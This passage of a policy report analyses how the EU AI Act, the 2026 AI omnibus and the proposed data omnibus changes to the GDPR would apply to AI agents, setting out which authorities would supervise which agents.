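The Act classifies systems by intended purpose, but a general agent has no particular purpose. Suppose a bakery with twelve staff asks its general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, someone who puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use can become its provider. The bakery might then have to compile a technical file and complete a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements), which realistically only the assistant's maker could do. The maker can avoid the high-risk category by excluding recruitment in its terms of use.

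Another difficulty is that a provider assesses a high-risk system before selling it, assuming the customer will use roughly the same system. But an agent may build up a memory and, as Nannini and colleagues describe, connect to tools that were not in its original catalogue. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, the Act unintentionally bans some agents while barely regulating most others.

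A stop button also helps less with agents than with older software. A recruiter can halt a ranking before anyone acts on it, but an agent can send a hospital letter to the wrong address within seconds. Such actions need oversight before they happen, as the Spanish authority recommends. Article 14 is flexible enough to require this, but largely leaves the choice to the provider and technical standards.

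*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that the Act's institutional setup suits conventional AI systems better than agents. It criticises how the Act divides up monitoring and enforcement, its reliance on industry self-regulation, and the resources governments have given it.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The Parliament approved the AI omnibus in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the governments, gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. High-risk systems already on sale by those dates come under the duties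 only if their design changes significantly, but few agents are likely to stay unchanged for long.

The omnibus also redistributed supervision. If the same provider makes both a general-purpose AI model and a system built on it, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, now has exclusive responsibility for that system under the Act. There are exceptions, including for law enforcement and financial institutions. Similar agents can therefore have different supervisors.

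| Agent | High-risk? | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A general assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model | Not for ordinary errands | AI Office |
| A recruitment agent that a model maker builds on its own model | Yes | AI Office |
| A recruitment agent that a start-up builds on another company's model | Yes | National authority |
| The travel company's agent, built on another company's model | No | National authority |
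| A bank's lending agent | Yes | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| A police agent that assesses suspects | Yes | Data protection authority or an equally independent body |

National AI supervisors have therefore lost authority over the most widely used agents, those that the large model makers offer under their own names. Data protection authorities keep all their powers over these agents, because Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. Ireland's DPC can still demand OpenAI's impact assessment for an agent or ban the agent from using personal data, regardless of the AI Office's view of the product.

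The AI Office and the DPC could reach different conclusions about the same agent. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar overlap in its 2023 Meta judgment. The Court allowed Germany's competition authority to rely on the GDPR, but required it to consult the data protection authorities and not to contradict their decisions. The AI Office would probably have to do the same if it needed to interpret the GDPR.

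The AI Office is also less independent than the data protection authorities, because it belongs to the Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and negotiates its trade agreements. That could make its decisions more coherent, since it can weigh several policies together, but it could also make the office easier for governments to pressure. Until December 2027 it will have few duties to enforce on the agents themselves. It can do more about the models they run on, because the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

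### Data protection authorities as AI supervisors

Data protection authorities may also supervise some systems under the AI Act. Article 74 requires governments to assign supervision of most high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, justice and elections either to their data protection authority or to a body with equivalent independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions under both the AI Act and data protection law.

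Beyond that, governments can choose which authorities to appoint. In July 2024 the EDPB recommended that they appoint data protection authorities for most other high-risk uses, but many preferred other bodies. Italy chose its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency, and the German government chose the federal network regulator. Ireland named the DPC as one of fifteen authorities, and Luxembourg's government proposed giving its data protection commission the leading role. An agent that screens job applicants could therefore be supervised by one authority in Luxembourg and two in Italy.

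The Act helps even an authority that has no formal role under it. Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights a way to obtain the documents companies must keep on Annex III systems. Providers must also tell deployers about their systems' accuracy and known risks, and deployers must use this information in their GDPR impact assessments. Reed and colleagues wanted authorities to get this kind of information from suppliers. The Act will require it for high-risk systems from December 2027, but not for the travel company's agent.

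### How the AI clause disappeared and came back

The data omnibus could change what the authorities enforce. Article 88c of the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would have let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. In a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS considered the article unnecessary because the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a legal ground for AI in Opinion 28/2024.

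The governments then negotiated in the Council, where a different country takes the chair every six months and drafts the compromises. According to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, Cyprus's first draft, in February, dropped the Commission's redesign of Article 22 on automated decisions (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026) but kept the rule on AI (*The Digital Omnibus*). In March, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

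By 15 April the governments had explicitly opposed the clause. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, was premature, because the next draft, of 21 May, moved the idea into the preamble, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under that text, AI processing "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", where appropriate and unless people's rights override it.

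Ireland took over the Council presidency on 1 July. In September a leaked Irish draft put the clause back into the law itself as Article 88bis, noyb reported. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) pointed out that the leaked version covered deployers as well as developers, so the travel company could rely on it too. The governments' ambassadors examined a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a 179-page text on 21 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

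*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, but noyb names Germany as a leading supporter of the AI clause. Both can be right, because Germany had proposed its own relaxation of the rules for AI in the talks, and its objections to the package included the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

| | Commission, November 2025 | EDPB and EDPS, February 2026 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
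|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Automated decisions allowed on listed conditions; the contract exception applies even if a human could decide | Keep the prohibition in principle | "Right not to be subject" restored; the contract point moves to the preamble | No further change reported |
| Legitimate interest for AI | New Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object | No special article needed | Preamble only, without the unconditional right | New Article 88bis, with the ordinary right to object |
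| The EDPB's tasks | Drafts common lists and templates for the Commission to adopt | The Commission should not define pseudonymisation | Sets the lists itself and gives an opinion on pseudonymisation | Explains pseudonymisation and anonymisation |

### Would Article 22 still require a human?

The Commission wanted to recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. More importantly, its proposal would let a company use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

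This could matter more to the insurer with 600 refusals a day than any other part of the package. It now has to explain why automation is necessary when it could hire twelve more people. Under the Commission's text, the option of hiring them would no longer count against it, so it could let its agent refuse claims and keep one employee for the customers who complain. It would still need explicit consent or a suitable law to use health data this way.

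The Council's May draft brought back the "right not to be subject" to such decisions, which Barczentewicz reads as preserving the prohibition in principle that the Court of Justice recognised in the SCHUFA case. The point about contracts remained only in the preamble, under which companies should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, as in the Commission's version. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it cannot override the articles, so the insurer could still lose despite having a good argument.

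White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* does not mention Article 22 in its summary of the October position, so the May draft remains the best guide to what governments want there. None of these versions extends Article 22 to actions it does not cover today, so an agent could still delete its owner's photographs without breaching it.

### Does the AI clause free companies from the GDPR?

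noyb thinks it nearly does. It argues that the October text makes any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including for people who have never been customers of an AI company and for data they entered decades ago. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls this "digital expropriation".

The clause seems narrower than that. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), Article 88bis allows processing based on a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR and keeps that article's balancing of interests. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, adopted three weeks after the Council's vote, keeps the usual three conditions: a legitimate interest, necessity and a fair balance. A clause that merely names AI as a legitimate interest would help with only the first.

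Suppose the travel company relies on Article 88bis to let its agent search six years of Marta's emails and guess which hotels she likes. The company could ask her instead. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company may not use this ground if a less intrusive method would reasonably work as well, so the search would probably still be illegal.

But noyb has a better argument than the one in its headline. Companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI, so a court might ask what the new article is for and conclude that legislators wanted to tip the balance towards AI companies. The Court of Justice reasoned this way in SCHUFA, when it rejected a reading of Article 22 that would have made its list of exceptions pointless. EDRi similarly warned that an earlier draft risked creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

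noyb also argues that the safeguards in Article 88bis add nothing, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures exist already. That is mostly true, and people would lose the unconditional right in the Commission's version. There may be one gain. The right to object now covers only processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, while Cornelißen reads the October text as extending it to AI processing on any legal ground. Marta could then object to what the agent does with her data under her contract.

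Sensitive data, such as health records, get a narrower exception that covers data that end up in training data by accident. Companies must delete such data on finding them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's answers and away from third parties. The May draft excluded from this exception sensitive data that reach a model through prompts while it is in use. This matters for agents because an email that an agent opens becomes part of the model's prompt. If the final law keeps the exclusion, the travel company will need the same justification as today before its agent uses the details of the hip operation.

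The clause would make some arguments harder for the authorities. The DPC persuaded several companies not to train on private messages by telling them that the practice breaks the GDPR. With Article 88bis in force, one of them might claim that the law now favours it. The DPC could answer that the people who wrote the messages never expected them to be used for training, but it would have to win that argument case by case, whereas a short statement has been enough so far.

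Some of the people who would apply the clause dislike it. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in Ireland's financial sector, in which 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent.

### Does the reform strengthen the EDPB?

Barczentewicz criticises the reform from the other side. His institute, the International Center for Law & Economics, generally favours lighter regulation and had asked legislators to settle questions the EDPB had left open. He complained that the May draft instead deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms and left the EDPB stronger than before.

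The first half of his complaint is now out of date, because the AI clause is back, and so is part of the reform of what counts as personal data. The October text keeps the old definition but adds an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. According to Cornelißen, such data would not be personal data for a third party who cannot identify the people behind them, though anyone processing them on another company's behalf would stay under the GDPR. An authority could therefore lose its power over some outside services that an agent calls, if those services receive only coded records and use them for their own purposes.

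The second half has held up better, though one of his examples is weak. He lists the EDPB's task of specifying criteria for Article 22 decisions based on profiling as an expansion, but Article 70 of the GDPR already gives it that task. The May draft would give the EDPB new powers to write guidelines on security measures and to decide, for the whole EU, which kinds of processing need an impact assessment. Each national authority now keeps its own list, and the Commission had wanted the final say on the common one. If the EDPB put agents that act on people's accounts on the common list, every company using one would have to assess it before launch, which would settle a point on which Freeths and the Spanish authority disagree.

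Under the May draft, national authorities were also to make sure their guidance does not contradict the EDPB's. This would not affect the Spanish Rule of 2 for now, because the EDPB has no guidelines on agents. Once it adopted some, Spain would have to align its guide with them. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but the authorities that move first would lose some of their freedom to go further. Cornelißen and Rudl both report that the October position keeps the EDPB's job of explaining pseudonymisation. The Council may have changed the other additions since May.

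Barczentewicz worries more about accountability, because courts seldom review the EDPB's guidelines and opinions directly. Article 88bis does little to ease this worry, since someone must still decide when a person's rights outweigh an AI company's interest, and the EDPB has just published its guidelines on that question.

A less noticed change in the May draft would require processors, such as a firm that hosts an agent's model or memory for a customer, to build data protection into their own services. Today the GDPR puts that duty on the controller. The ICO and Reed and colleagues have both argued for controls higher up the supply chain, and this change would add some. It would still not cover a developer that publishes an open-weight model and never handles the data.

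### Fewer breach notices

Under the October text, companies would report a personal data breach to their authority only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The EDPB and the EDPS supported a higher threshold, which is understandable given that authorities receive thousands of notices a year.

An agent that sends Marta's itinerary to another customer with the same name would then probably go unreported, while one that sends out her mother's hospital letter would still be reported. But a faulty agent may make many small mistakes before it makes a serious one. Companies would still have to record every breach, and an authority could ask to see those records, but it would first need a reason to ask.

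### What Parliament may do

The Council cannot begin talks until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, and Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, jointly lead the file for the industry and civil liberties committees respectively. Kaljurand warned in January that with special rules for AI "the technological neutrality of the GDPR will no longer exist". Latvia raised the same objection.

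Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers all of them. According to Rijo, it rates 248 of those from the European People's Party as weakening privacy. noyb is a campaign group, but the number suggests that Parliament is divided enough to end up on either side of the Council's position.

There is also little outside enthusiasm to push a deal along. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, that industry calls the EU's deregulation too slow and digital rights groups say it goes too far. Berjon's expert report for the negotiators, *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, finds that a few of the data provisions achieve real simplification but that more would work against the Commission's own aims.

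The AI omnibus went from a provisional deal on 7 May to final approval in less than eight weeks, but there is still no deal on the data omnibus, the other part of the package. So authorities will probably be applying the present GDPR to agents for most of 2027, and perhaps longer.

### Other regulators with a claim

Financial supervisors have the strongest claim to oversee AI agents in their own field. The AI Act normally puts them in charge of supervising high-risk AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services. Their staff also see these firms' routine reports, a level of access few data protection authorities can match. If a bank's lending agent goes wrong, the financial supervisor may contact the bank before the data protection authority does.

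Consumer authorities could act on harms the GDPR does not cover, for instance if a company advertises an agent as reliable and it cancels holidays by mistake. Italy's consumer authority obtained permanent warnings from DeepSeek after the data protection authority's ban had failed to make the company accept Italian law. Individuals will gain another remedy from a new EU directive on product liability, which national laws must implement by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and covers the destruction of private data, so someone whose defective agent deletes ten years of photographs could sue its maker without proving negligence. Courts would then set a standard for a harm that data protection authorities struggle to address.

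In the United States, new state laws on frontier AI, the most powerful models, focus on catastrophic risks. California's requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither covers what an AI assistant may do in someone's mailbox. Congress is considering three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, comes closer to covering agents because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
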